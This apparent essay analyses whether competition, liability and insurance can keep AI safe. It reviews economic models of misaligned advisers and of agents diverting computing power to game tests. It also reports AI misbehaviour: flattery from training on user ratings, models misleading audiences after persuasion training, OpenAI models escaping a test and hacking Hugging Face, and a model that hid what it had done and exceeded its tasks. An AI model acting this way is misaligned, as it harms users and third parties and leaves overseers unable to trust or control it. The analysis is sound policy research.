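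Ramakrishnan's most serious worry is that liability can discourage laboratories from looking for dangers. Any danger they find becomes evidence that a future opponent can use in court, and if they never look, they can plead ignorance. Yet society depends on the laboratories to discover what their systems might do. He concludes that liability on its own is "in certain respects perverse", and that government or independent experts must be able to check that developers investigate the risks beforehand.

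### Insurance and the problem of proof

Compulsory insurance is a natural remedy when a company can't pay for the damage it causes. If the $50 billion company had to insure against the whole $500 billion, a fair premium for the extra risk would be $5 billion, five times what the company would gain by launching early. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the model and charge less for a safer one. This would be a private version of an approval process, which ought to appeal to people who distrust officials.

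But insurers set prices from past claims, and there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. A $500 billion claim would also exceed what insurers worldwide normally pay for natural disasters in a year. Insurers would probably insist on capping the payout, and with a $50 billion cap the premium would be $0.5 billion, so the company would launch after all.

ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares liability for harm caused by AI agents with two alternatives. One is immunity for companies, which in principle encourages them to be open about their practices. Immunity would give laboratories less reason to avoid learning about risks, but it would also remove the threat of damages. The other is a fund that compensates victims quickly without deciding who was at fault. Such a fund would encourage safety only if dangerous companies had to pay more into it than careful ones.

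All forms of liability also require someone to connect the harm to a company. Suppose criminals break into a bank with the help of an AI agent. A start-up built the agent on an open model, and it ran on another company's cloud. The bank might blame any of these companies, and each could blame the criminals or one of the others. The model's developer could add that the criminals would otherwise have used a rival's model, which may well be true.

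Fault is easier to establish in some cases. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that a court needn't examine a self-driving car's software to find fault when the car runs a red light. Ramakrishnan would extend this reasoning to AI models, so that a jury could infer a developer's negligence if its model did something that would be a serious crime for a person. This would help victims who can't see inside a laboratory, but they would still have to show that the model caused the harm.

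Victims also have to learn that they were harmed. Kahn reports that Anthropic told the relevant governments about two incidents involving one of its agents only months after they happened. The company had apparently just found them in its own records. The White House then ordered frontier companies to disclose all such incidents and help repair the damage. That order was a form of regulation, and it made liability more useful.

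Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that a developer was careless. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm, arguing that victims can't prove what is "locked inside" a laboratory. The bill also responds to contracts in which developers pass liability to smaller companies that can't fix the model. Kahn warns that strict liability could hold back open-source AI and push developers into their customers' businesses. A developer that publishes its weights can't supervise the people who use them, and one that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to do their work itself.

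### New rules in Europe and Congress

From 9 December 2026, a new European Union directive treats standalone software as a product and makes its producer strictly liable for defects. An injured person has to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the producer was careless. The directive also lets a court presume a defect or a causal link when one is likely but technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove. But only individuals can claim under it, so a bank or hospital that an AI agent had attacked would have to rely on other laws.

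Constantin says these rules match Sacks's recommendation to use liability instead of an approval process. But the EU also has its AI Act, which lets regulators fine AI companies, so it doesn't rely on liability alone. The EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, and some politicians want to revive the idea. One of them, the Italian member of the European Parliament Brando Benifei, discusses the gaps with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. Responsibility is still difficult to divide among the companies that build, adapt and use a system, and recent incidents have raised the question of who pays for harm done during testing, before the product goes on sale.

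Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Some Republicans also support liability, including Senator Josh Hawley, who objected to giving AI companies an antitrust exemption and proposed to "make them liable for whatever bad stuff their bots do". In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) agrees with Hawley but complains that people on the libertarian right treat liability as an argument against regulation. He quotes the investor Mark Cuban, who pointed out to Sacks that somebody would first have to pass new laws for AI or work out how the old ones apply.

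The draft SAFE AI Act, which Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet*, combines the two approaches. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would protect people who never bought the product or signed its contract, such as the owners of computers that a stray agent attacks. The word "unintended" suggests that the clause might not cover harm that a criminal deliberately uses a model to cause. The clause also wouldn't change the choice facing the $50 billion company, which couldn't pay the full $500 billion it would owe. But the draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might find the danger before the launch.

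## What economic models say about competition and safety

People who expect markets to make AI safe mostly argue from examples, such as carmakers that advertise airbags. A few economists and computer scientists have modeled the argument mathematically. Their models are very simplified, but they require explicit assumptions about who suffers when an AI system misbehaves and who can do something about it. Whether competition helps depends largely on those two assumptions.

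### How biased advisers can end up giving honest advice

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that several misaligned AI systems can serve a user as well as one aligned system would, provided that the companies behind them compete and their biases roughly cancel out.

Their main example is a doctor who consults AI systems that belong to drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drug. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all patients do better on drug A and half on drug B, and that only the AI systems can tell which patient needs which. This table gives each party's utility, a number for how good the result is from its point of view:

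| | Doctor | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient needs A and gets A | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Patient needs A but gets B | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Patient needs B but gets A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Patient needs B and gets B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Each company's utility is the doctor's plus 0.3 if she prescribes its drug, or minus 0.3 if she prescribes its rival's. The average of the two companies' utilities therefore always equals the doctor's.

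Suppose company A's system recommends drug A for everyone and the doctor follows its advice. She averages 0.5, company A averages 0.8 and company B only 0.2. Company B can win her over by offering a system that gives honest advice, which raises both her average and its own to 0.7. Company B would gain a little more from a system only slightly more honest than company A's, but then company A could win her back with an even more honest one. As in a price war, this ends only when the advice is completely honest.

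Collina and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which requires the user's utility to lie in or near the convex hull of the providers' utilities. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of those utilities, where the weights can't be negative and must add up to one. With two providers, the hull is like a straight line between two points, with the doctor halfway along it. With three, it is like a triangle, and a new provider that wants something different makes it larger.

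The proof starts by supposing that the user gets worse advice than an aligned system would give her. Any provider could win her over by offering an aligned system. If none of them wants to, each provider's utility must be at least as high now as it would be if she used one, and so must every weighted average of their utilities. But one of those averages is the user's own utility, which an aligned system would raise. At least one provider would therefore gain by offering such a system, so the bad advice can't last. If the closest average differs from her utility by up to ε (epsilon), she gets at least what an aligned system would give her, minus 2ε.

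A decision-maker who collects several biased opinions also needs the providers to react to each other. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer where two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and the lawyers' biases cancel exactly. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor presents no useful evidence, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer arranges the evidence so that the judge acquits every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. The judge then averages 1.67, compared with 2 if the lawyers competed.

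### When every provider has the same bias

Now suppose both systems in the medical example favour drug A, perhaps because its maker sponsors them. Every weighted average of their utilities also favours drug A, so the hull no longer contains the doctor's utility. If both systems recommend drug A for everyone, each provider averages 0.8. A provider that switched to honest advice would attract the doctor but average only 0.7, so neither switches. The closest weighted average now differs from the doctor's utility by 0.3, so the theorem guarantees her only 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, less than the 0.5 she could get by tossing a coin.

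A third company with even a slight bias towards drug B would restore the full guarantee, because some weighted average would again cancel the biases. This is a good argument for keeping the market open to newcomers, as accelerationists want. But newcomers help only if their biases differ from those of existing companies. If every developer trains its systems on human ratings, for example, they may all learn to prefer pleasing answers over true ones, and no weighted average would cancel that shared bias.

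Collina and colleagues also consider developers who all aim for the user's utility but miss it at random. The errors then tend to cancel if the group is large enough. With ten possible actions and ten possible states of the world, the paper's formula requires 415 independent systems to give a 95% chance that ε is at most 0.1. Fewer might be enough in practice, since the formula assumes equal weights and allows for the worst case, but the world has only a handful of frontier developers.

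Their errors aren't independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' wrong answers on multiple-choice tests. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the answers to 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

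If three forecasters make equally large errors, averaging their forecasts removes two-thirds of the error variance when the errors are independent, but only about 15% when the correlation is 0.77. However, the 0.77 correlation is between errors of fact and prediction, while the theorem is about what providers want. Two companies could make the same mistakes about geography and still favour different drugs. The evidence therefore counts heavily against relying on random errors to cancel, but is less relevant to companies with opposing commercial interests.

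Collina and colleagues tested how closely a weighted average of AI systems could match human judgements. In one experiment, they gave a language model 1,000 moral dilemmas and let its answers stand for a person's, then reworded its instructions in 100 ways to create imperfect copies. The best weighted average of the copies had about half the error of the best single copy. In another, which used real people's film ratings, averaging reduced the error by more than 70%. But each set of copies came from a single model, so these results don't show how much rival companies' systems differ. An experiment on opinion polls is more informative, because it used nine existing language models and real respondents' answers. A weighted average again matched people better than any single model.

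In the paper's simulations of markets with up to six providers, the user never did worse than the theorem predicts, and in most cases adding a second provider already helped her considerably. This is encouraging for anyone who worries that AI has too few competitors.

The theorem has two more serious limits. It assumes that the user knows how each system behaves before she chooses, which is false if a system behaves well only during tests. It also assumes that the systems only give advice, which she then acts on, and this is false of autonomous agents.

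The user's utility is also the only measure of success, even if she is a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack. If every provider is sufficiently reluctant to help criminals, they share a bias against her and the guarantee fails, which protects other people. But a single provider without that reluctance is enough to restore the guarantee, so competition can help the criminal for the same reason it can help the honest doctor.

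### Safety between a provider and its business customers

Many people use AI through a business that has built a product on another company's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how much each of these companies would spend on safety. In the paper, one provider sells several competing firms access to its model. For example, the firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agencies' reputations.

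The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model, then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. Each agency can add safety training of its own before it competes for customers. In a simple case of Tsoy's formula, an agency's cost per booking is

c + h / (k + √n),

where c is the cost with a perfectly trained model, h determines the cost of accidents, k is the agency's own safety training and n is the provider's. The square root is there because general training helps a travel agency less than training on its own conversations.

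An agency keeps adding safety training until a little more would cost as much as it saved. Competition gives it an extra reason to add more, since an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Part of the profit it gains this way is profit its rivals lose, so the agencies would make more money as a group if they all spent less on safety. With five agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 means identical), each chatbot gets about 53% more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit.

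This result supports the market argument, but the industry's profit is a low standard. If the standard also includes what customers gain from cheaper travel, the same agencies provide about 3% too little training. If their services are more alike (0.8 on the scale), they provide about 9% too much. Even this broader standard leaves out the direct harm accidents do to customers.

More competitors can also reduce safety. With similarity back at 0.5, raising the number of agencies from two to ten cuts each chatbot's safety training by about a third. Each agency wants to beat its rivals, but it has fewer customers and lower profits, so preventing accidents saves it less money.

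The provider's safety training benefits every agency, but the provider receives only part of that benefit through its fees. If it gets half of the gains and charges a flat subscription, it does only a quarter as much training as would be best for the industry, assuming the agencies also do some of their own. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has already done the training.

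If a model provider spends little on safety, the travel agencies that use its model for their chatbots may make up the difference themselves. Safety is then more expensive but not reduced, since each agency has to do similar work. The provider's low spending is more harmful when the agencies can't do that work. A travel agency can teach a chatbot its cancellation rules, but it can hardly find out whether the underlying model deceives its testers.

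Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard for either the provider or the agencies never reduces total safety training, whereas in an earlier model a weak rule backfired. But a very strict standard could make AI unprofitable, causing the provider to leave the market or the agencies to stop using the AI. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider would change only the fees, because the provider would pass on the expense.

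Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become rarer with more training. In the model, accidents give the agency a reason to do more training only if they hurt the agency itself, through a damaged reputation or a fine. In the simple case above, an agency that bears only a tenth of the harm its chatbot causes gives it about a third as much safety training as it would if it bore all the harm, and the chatbot has about three times as many accidents.

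### AI agents that divert computing power

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) presents a model centred on harm to the whole economy. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In his model, AI agents decide how to use the firms' computing power. An agent can do useful work or divert some of that power to a task its owner never authorised. For instance, a programming agent might use it to find ways to pass tests without writing software that works.

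The agent tries to maximise the sum of two things: the profit its firm expects to keep and a separate reward for the unauthorised task. If a is the computing power it puts to useful work and b the power it diverts, it stops diverting more when

m × (extra profit from a little more a) = ψ / (b₀ + b).

This is the agent's first-order condition, which holds when the agent can't gain by diverting slightly more or less power. On the left, m is the share of profit the firm can expect to keep after any economy-wide disaster. On the right is the extra reward from diverting a little more. The constant ψ (psi) sets how much that reward counts compared with profit, and b₀ sets how quickly the extra reward shrinks as the agent diverts more.

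Prices restrain diversion by raising the left-hand side. When agents throughout the economy divert more power, firms have less useful computing to combine with labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. An extra unit of useful computing then earns more profit, because useful computing is scarcer and the labour it needs is cheaper. The agents therefore divert less than they would have at the old wage.

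The wage effect is fairly small with the numbers in Pinter's main example. Halving useful computing raises the profit from adding a little more of it by 59% if wages stay the same, and by 74% once they have fallen. So most of the restraint comes from scarcity inside the firm. But output, wages and total profits all fall when agents divert more.

The restraint depends on the optimistic assumption that the agent wants its firm to make money. The left-hand side would be zero for an agent that cared only about passing tests, whatever happened to wages. Prices can influence partly aligned agents, but they don't make an agent care about profit.

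### Why the same economy can have little diversion or a lot

Diversion can also harm people outside the firm. Pinter gives the example of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and in his model total diversion, X, raises the probability of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income. That probability is

q = 1 − e^(−ξX),

where ξ (xi) measures how sensitive the risk is to diversion. If a disaster leaves people with a fraction ρ of their income, then m = 1 − (1 − ρ)q.

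A disaster reduces the firm's profit, but the agent keeps its reward for passing the test. When other agents divert more, m falls and useful work becomes less attractive, so each agent has a reason to divert more too. This incentive works against the restraint that prices provide, but it would disappear if a disaster reduced the agent's reward in the same proportion as the firm's profit.

If the risk is sensitive enough, expectations can sustain very different outcomes. When agents expect little diversion, profits look safe and they mostly do useful work. When they expect a lot, profits look doomed and they divert most of their computing power. In one of Pinter's examples, a disaster destroys 99% of income and there are three equilibria, meaning outcomes in which the agents' expectations turn out to be correct. The last two columns follow from his formulas:

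| Equilibrium | Computing power diverted | Probability of disaster | Profit firms expect to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low diversion | 3% | 14% | 86% |
| Middle | 35% | 83% | 18% |
| High diversion | 87% | 99% | 2% |

The middle equilibrium is unstable. If agents expected diversion slightly above 35%, they would divert more than they expected, and repeated adjustments would move the economy to the high equilibrium. Slightly lower expectations would move it to the low one.

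These numbers illustrate the mechanism and aren't a forecast. In the example, ψ is 0.023 and ξ is 5. With ψ below about 0.017, the agents would divert nothing, even though their aims were still misaligned. With ψ above about 0.027, only the high-diversion equilibrium would remain, so slightly worse agents could turn a modest problem into a disaster. If ξ were below about 2.9, Pinter's condition guarantees there would be only one equilibrium. Whether markets provide a stable restraint therefore depends on how easily one firm's misbehaving agents can damage the rest of the economy.

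### When investment in AI is too high

Pinter next lets firms choose how much computing power to install. With one industry, they install too much. A firm compares what the computing power costs with the profit it will bring, but takes wages and the risk of disaster as given. It ignores three effects that appear when all firms expand together:

- Wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and leads agents to divert more.
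- The extra diversion makes a disaster more likely, which reduces the profit that firms expect to keep and leads agents to divert still more.
- The disaster itself is more likely to happen.

In Pinter's example, the last unit of computing power that firms install takes 0.200 from social welfare and adds only 0.141. Welfare would be highest with about 14% less computing power. The general result applies when agents divert some power and a small increase in diversion doesn't set off an even larger increase. If firms hire workers before the agents decide what to do, the wage effect disappears, but both effects of the disaster risk remain.

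A small cut by all firms together would therefore make people better off, although no firm would gain by cutting alone. This is the kind of coordination that Sacks called a cartel. The model supports a modest cut but not a ban, because past some point the lost output would be worth more than the reduction in risk.

Adding a second industry can reverse the conclusion. Suppose one industry makes software and the other makes devices that need software. If the device makers install more computing power, they produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. The software agents then have more reason to do useful work. Total diversion can fall even if the agents in the device industry divert some of the new computing power.

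In Pinter's numerical example, agents divert about 61% of computing power in software but only 0.25% in devices. Adding one unit to the software industry increases total diversion by about 0.63 units, while adding one to the device industry reduces it by about 0.02. The market invests too much in software AI and too little in device AI. Pinter also tried 27 combinations of rewards for diversion. A small expansion of the device industry raised welfare in 25 of them but reduced diversion in only 14. In the other 11 cases where welfare rose, the gain in useful production outweighed the extra risk.

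An accelerationist can fairly use this to argue that more AI sometimes makes the economy safer. But the benefit comes from expanding the industry whose agents already behave well, and it disappears if people can easily replace software with devices. The example also gives some support to general restraint, because a small charge on computing power in both industries raised welfare in all 27 cases. In the main example, a charge on software alone did more good than a charge on both, while a charge on devices alone did harm. To target the charge, a government would therefore need to know which agents were misbehaving.

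Pinter finds that moving some spending from computing power to checking on agents, for example with hidden tests they can't easily game, improves welfare. If every firm spends more on checking but keeps the same computing power, useful production and wages rise, which gives agents a new reason to divert, so the net effect can be good or bad. Cutting computing power at the same time avoids this problem, since useful output stays about the same while diversion falls. This gives some support to proposals like Larsen and Dean's, which would move computing power away from making models more capable, although the firms in Pinter's model use AI rather than develop it.

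### Parameter values from AI models

To find out which equilibrium is realistic, Pinter had AI models estimate the most important numbers. He collected three assessments from each of four models, made by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. For 10,000 hypothetical software firms over one year, the models estimated how much computing power agents would divert, how likely a disaster would be if they diverted 10%, and how much income would remain afterward.

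With the models' central estimates, each of the 12 assessments leads to a single equilibrium, in which agents divert between 1% and 7% of computing power and the yearly probability of a disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%. The risk of disaster adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion, so the dangerous feedback has little effect. Pinter says this is the situation "for now".

This is weak evidence that the economy is safe. Low diversion is mostly an assumption, because the AI models supplied that estimate themselves. Models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, so 12 similar answers are much weaker evidence than 12 independent ones. If the models are misaligned in the way Pinter fears, their estimates of how much they would divert are also unreliable. Some of their pessimistic scenarios were far worse, with disaster probabilities of about 68% and 83% in two of the 36.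 Pinter also found that numbers within the ranges one model had given could produce three equilibria, though the model had not suggested that combination.

### Whether harm falls on buyers or on outsiders

The favourable results come mainly from cases where the people who choose an AI system also suffer when it misbehaves. The doctor switches providers because the bad advice harms her patients. The travel agency pays for safety training because it loses money when its chatbot makes mistakes. Even in Pinter's model, prices limit diversion because a firm loses profit when its own agent wastes computing power.

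Users and firms have much less reason to choose a safer system when the harm falls on outsiders. If an agent's attack on a stranger's computers makes an economy-wide disaster more likely, the firm that runs the agent bears only a tiny part of the added risk. Suppose the attack adds $1 million in total to the expected losses of 10,000 equally exposed firms, including the agent's own. That firm's share is $100, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, while the firms together should be willing to spend up to $1 million. Fines and liability can shift some of this harm back to the firm, which raises h in Tsoy's formula.

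The favourable results also depend on buyers knowing how a system behaves. The doctor in the model of Collina and colleagues knows how good each system's advice is, and the travel agencies know how much accidents cost them. Pinter's owners know their agents' objectives but can't control their actions, and that lack of control is enough to produce bad outcomes in his model. Owners who didn't know their agents' objectives would probably do no better.

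The number of competitors has a less consistent effect. More providers help the user if their biases differ, but more travel agencies can mean less safety training at each. Pinter also considers a single AI provider that controls the agents at many firms. This provider would take the risk of disaster more seriously, because its clients would bear more of the harm. But it would also have a reason to divert more, because diversion lowers the wages its clients pay. Either effect can be larger.

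These models give accelerationists a reason to oppose rules that would leave only a few similar developers in business, but not to oppose all rules. Minimum standards increase safety training in Tsoy's model, and a general charge on computing power improves welfare in Pinter's examples. The aims of AI companies and their systems are fixed in all three models, so the models can't show whether competition would gradually replace badly behaved systems with better ones.

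## What competition has done to AI systems so far

Competition can change an AI system's goals, because developers keep training their models on what customers prefer. There is evidence that this training can make a model more useful to people, and also that it can just make the model better at telling them what they like to hear.

### An experiment with three simulated markets

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over an audience, then checked how often the models misled it. The title alludes to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which the god Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value to keep up with everyone else. El and Zou used two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, in three markets:

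- In sales, the model read the Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote a pitch for it.
- In elections, it read the biography of a candidate for Congress and wrote a campaign statement.
- On social media, it read a news article and wrote a post about it.

The model wrote two versions of each message. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated twenty people with different personalities, who each commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most people preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written beforehand. This method is called rejection fine-tuning because it discards the losing version. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments, which give more information about why a message won. Each market had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing.

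GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, then looked for false or misleading claims in the test messages. In the table below, a win rate of 50% would mean that training had not made the model any more persuasive. The last column gives the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged, for misrepresenting the product in sales and for disinformation in the other two markets:

| Market and model | Training | Win rate against the untrained model | Flagged messages, before and after training |
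|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.9% → 1.4% |
| Sales, Qwen | Text feedback | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.3% → 2.4% |
| Sales, Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.7% → 7.0% |
| Elections, Qwen | Text feedback | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
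| Elections, Llama | Text feedback | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.7% → 4.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.8% → 6.6% |
| Social media, Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Training made the models more persuasive in all twelve cases and less truthful in ten, although they were instructed to stick to the facts. The campaign statements also became more populist, and the social media posts encouraged harmful behaviour more often. One trained model wrote that a case for a Garmin watch was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article had said at least 78.

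The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from a different training run. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama gained 6.3 percentage points in sales and its misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. With text feedback, it gained 5.9 points and its misrepresentation rose by 14.0%. The summary's election figures combine results from different models. Its social media figures come from the same run, in which Qwen, trained with text feedback, gained 7.5 points and its disinformation rose by 188.6%.

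### How much the experiment shows

These percentages make some of the changes look larger than they are. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is from about 23 misleading pitches to about 27, out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. The rise in disinformation from Qwen is much harder to explain by chance, since its false posts went from about 17 to 49. But Llama's fell from about 80 to 57 while it was winning more readers, so training on approval doesn't always make a model less honest.

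Deception also explains little of the models' success. Misleading pitches made up 2.6% of Llama's total after text feedback. Even if all of them won, and honest pitches in their place would have won half the time, deception would account for only 1.3 points of the 5.9-point gain in win rate. A seller could delete the misleading pitches and keep most of the extra sales. This supports the market argument, because honesty would lose the company few sales. But a company that measures only sales has no reason to look for misleading pitches.

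The simulated shoppers couldn't punish a lie, because they never saw the Amazon description or received the product. A real customer who buys a silicone watch case and gets a plastic one can return it and leave a bad review. The experiment therefore leaves out much of what keeps real sellers honest. It is more realistic for politics and news, where people may never find out that a claim was false.

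El and Zou checked one of their results with real people, who preferred the pitches of the Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulated shoppers had preferred them 55.9% of the time, so their preferences closely matched people's in that case. The test covered only sales and measured how persuasive the pitches were, so it doesn't show that people reward deception.

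The two models are also tiny by the standards of 2026, and a large developer would normally add safety training before releasing a product. Competition may not have caused all of the extra deception. With rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misleading pitches rose by 57% although its sales hardly improved. Perhaps any further training on sales pitches would have made it more misleading. El and Zou could test this by training a model on randomly chosen pitches and seeing whether it became as misleading. For now, the experiment is decent evidence that training a model to please an audience can make it less truthful without anyone intending it, but weak evidence of how often this happens in real markets.

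### When users preferred flattery

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025 with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. It updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and for the first time trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like answers that agree with them. The updated model praised absurd business ideas and congratulated a user who claimed to have stopped taking their medication.

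OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later, after users had posted many examples of its flattery on social media. The company explained in May that the update had done well in its usual tests and that people who tried it had liked it. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and user feedback, and it had no specific test for flattery. It promised to treat such faults as a reason to block future launches.

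An accelerationist can point out that no regulator would have acted within three days. But customer approval had also caused the problem. OpenAI let a small group try the update before launch, and their reaction counted in its favour. People noticed the problem after launch because the flattery was crude enough to laugh at and share. A model that flattered users slightly more subtly would have passed the same tests and drawn far fewer complaints, since few people object to being told their plan is good.

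In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter users less. So many users protested that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Many of them missed a warm and familiar companion and did not necessarily want to be deceived. Still, a company watching its subscriptions would conclude that reducing flattery can lose customers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

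Flattery mainly affects the people who use a model, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models harmed companies that had no part in the test the models were taking. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems and that it didn't know which model was behind the attack. The following week OpenAI said its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had deliberately weakened their safeguards for the test, and the models had broken out of it.

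The first harm fell on Hugging Face, which had to investigate the intrusion and reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events before OpenAI came forward. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents had run their own code on 41 of the company's production systems. The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies* describes further damage. AI agents had also breached Australian government systems, and Young's *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised in September for its response.

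OpenAI also suffered, mostly by losing time. It paused some of its training for two weeks and announced new security measures, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. It also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the attack, and asked METR and the research organisation Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved (OpenAI, 2026). It shelved the unreleased model, which it had never planned to sell.

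The company also held back its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices and tested whether the model was dangerously good at hacking. Based on the results, OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that the rating means Astra may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI launched it anyway on 3 September, 44 days after admitting responsibility for the attack, but at first only to selected organisations. It reserved the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

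Then, on 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had not followed instructions closely enough in internal tests, had tried to hide what it had or hadn't done, and had gone beyond its tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that the company wanted its models to be safe during development as well as after release (*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray, 2026).

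Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that the new model was more persistent in completing its tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want persistence from an agent that works for hours without help, but it also makes the agent more likely to look for a way round restrictions that block its task. Commercial pressure therefore pushes developers towards a quality that can make their systems dangerous, although customers also want an agent that stops when it should.

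### Discipline that came after the harm

The cancellation is the best recent evidence that companies will give up sales to avoid releasing an unsafe product. OpenAI found the faults before any customer did, and its reports don't mention an order from a regulator. Customers would also have hated the faults, because a business that lets an agent into its email and accounts needs to know what the agent did there, and an agent that lies about it is close to useless.

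But OpenAI also had to worry about critics and the government. Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the company had faced weeks of fierce criticism over models that escaped from tests and hacked commercial and government websites. The announcement came a day before Trump met the heads of the industry and they signed the White House accord. A company in that position might cancel a doubtful model to please the president or avoid stricter rules, even if it expected customers to buy it. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each of these reasons mattered.

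Whatever the reason for the cancellation, market pressure hadn't prevented the July attack. OpenAI concluded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI wasn't unusually careless by the standards of the industry, because Anthropic and Meta admitted in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. All three companies had strong commercial reasons to build reliable products. But customers don't see how a company contains its experiments, so they hadn't rewarded the companies that did it well.

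The public found out about OpenAI's part in the attack because Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and announced it. If the intrusion had been harder to detect, OpenAI might have faced no consequences. Even after the announcement, information came slowly. Three days after OpenAI's admission, executives at other AI companies were demanding more details (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI and two independent firms published technical reports on 26 August, but the company still hadn't disclosed everything (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

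The summer's events look like late market discipline combined with a good deal of political pressure. Late discipline can still be useful. Airlines became very safe partly by learning from crashes, and the events of July probably made OpenAI more careful with GPT-6.1 Astra. But learning from accidents works only if the first one is small enough to recover from, and Amodei fears a far larger one.

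### What customers reward

Companies evidently believe that safety helps to sell AI. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most intelligent and aligned system to date. Buyers have no simple way to check this advertising claim. There is little evidence of what customers pay for, and it is mixed.

Business customers seem to choose mainly on performance. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, they said they changed models more to get better results than to save money, and only 11% had switched supplier in the previous year. Better results can include fewer mistakes, so these customers are partly rewarding reliability. But because so few of them switch in a normal year, a scandal is less of a threat to an AI supplier than to a restaurant.

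It would be hard to measure how many customers OpenAI lost over the July attack, because the company launched a much better model only six weeks later. Customers who wanted to punish OpenAI also had few alternatives with a clean record, since Anthropic and Meta had reported similar incidents. They could still have chosen the company that responded best, but they would have needed to know much more about each company's precautions.

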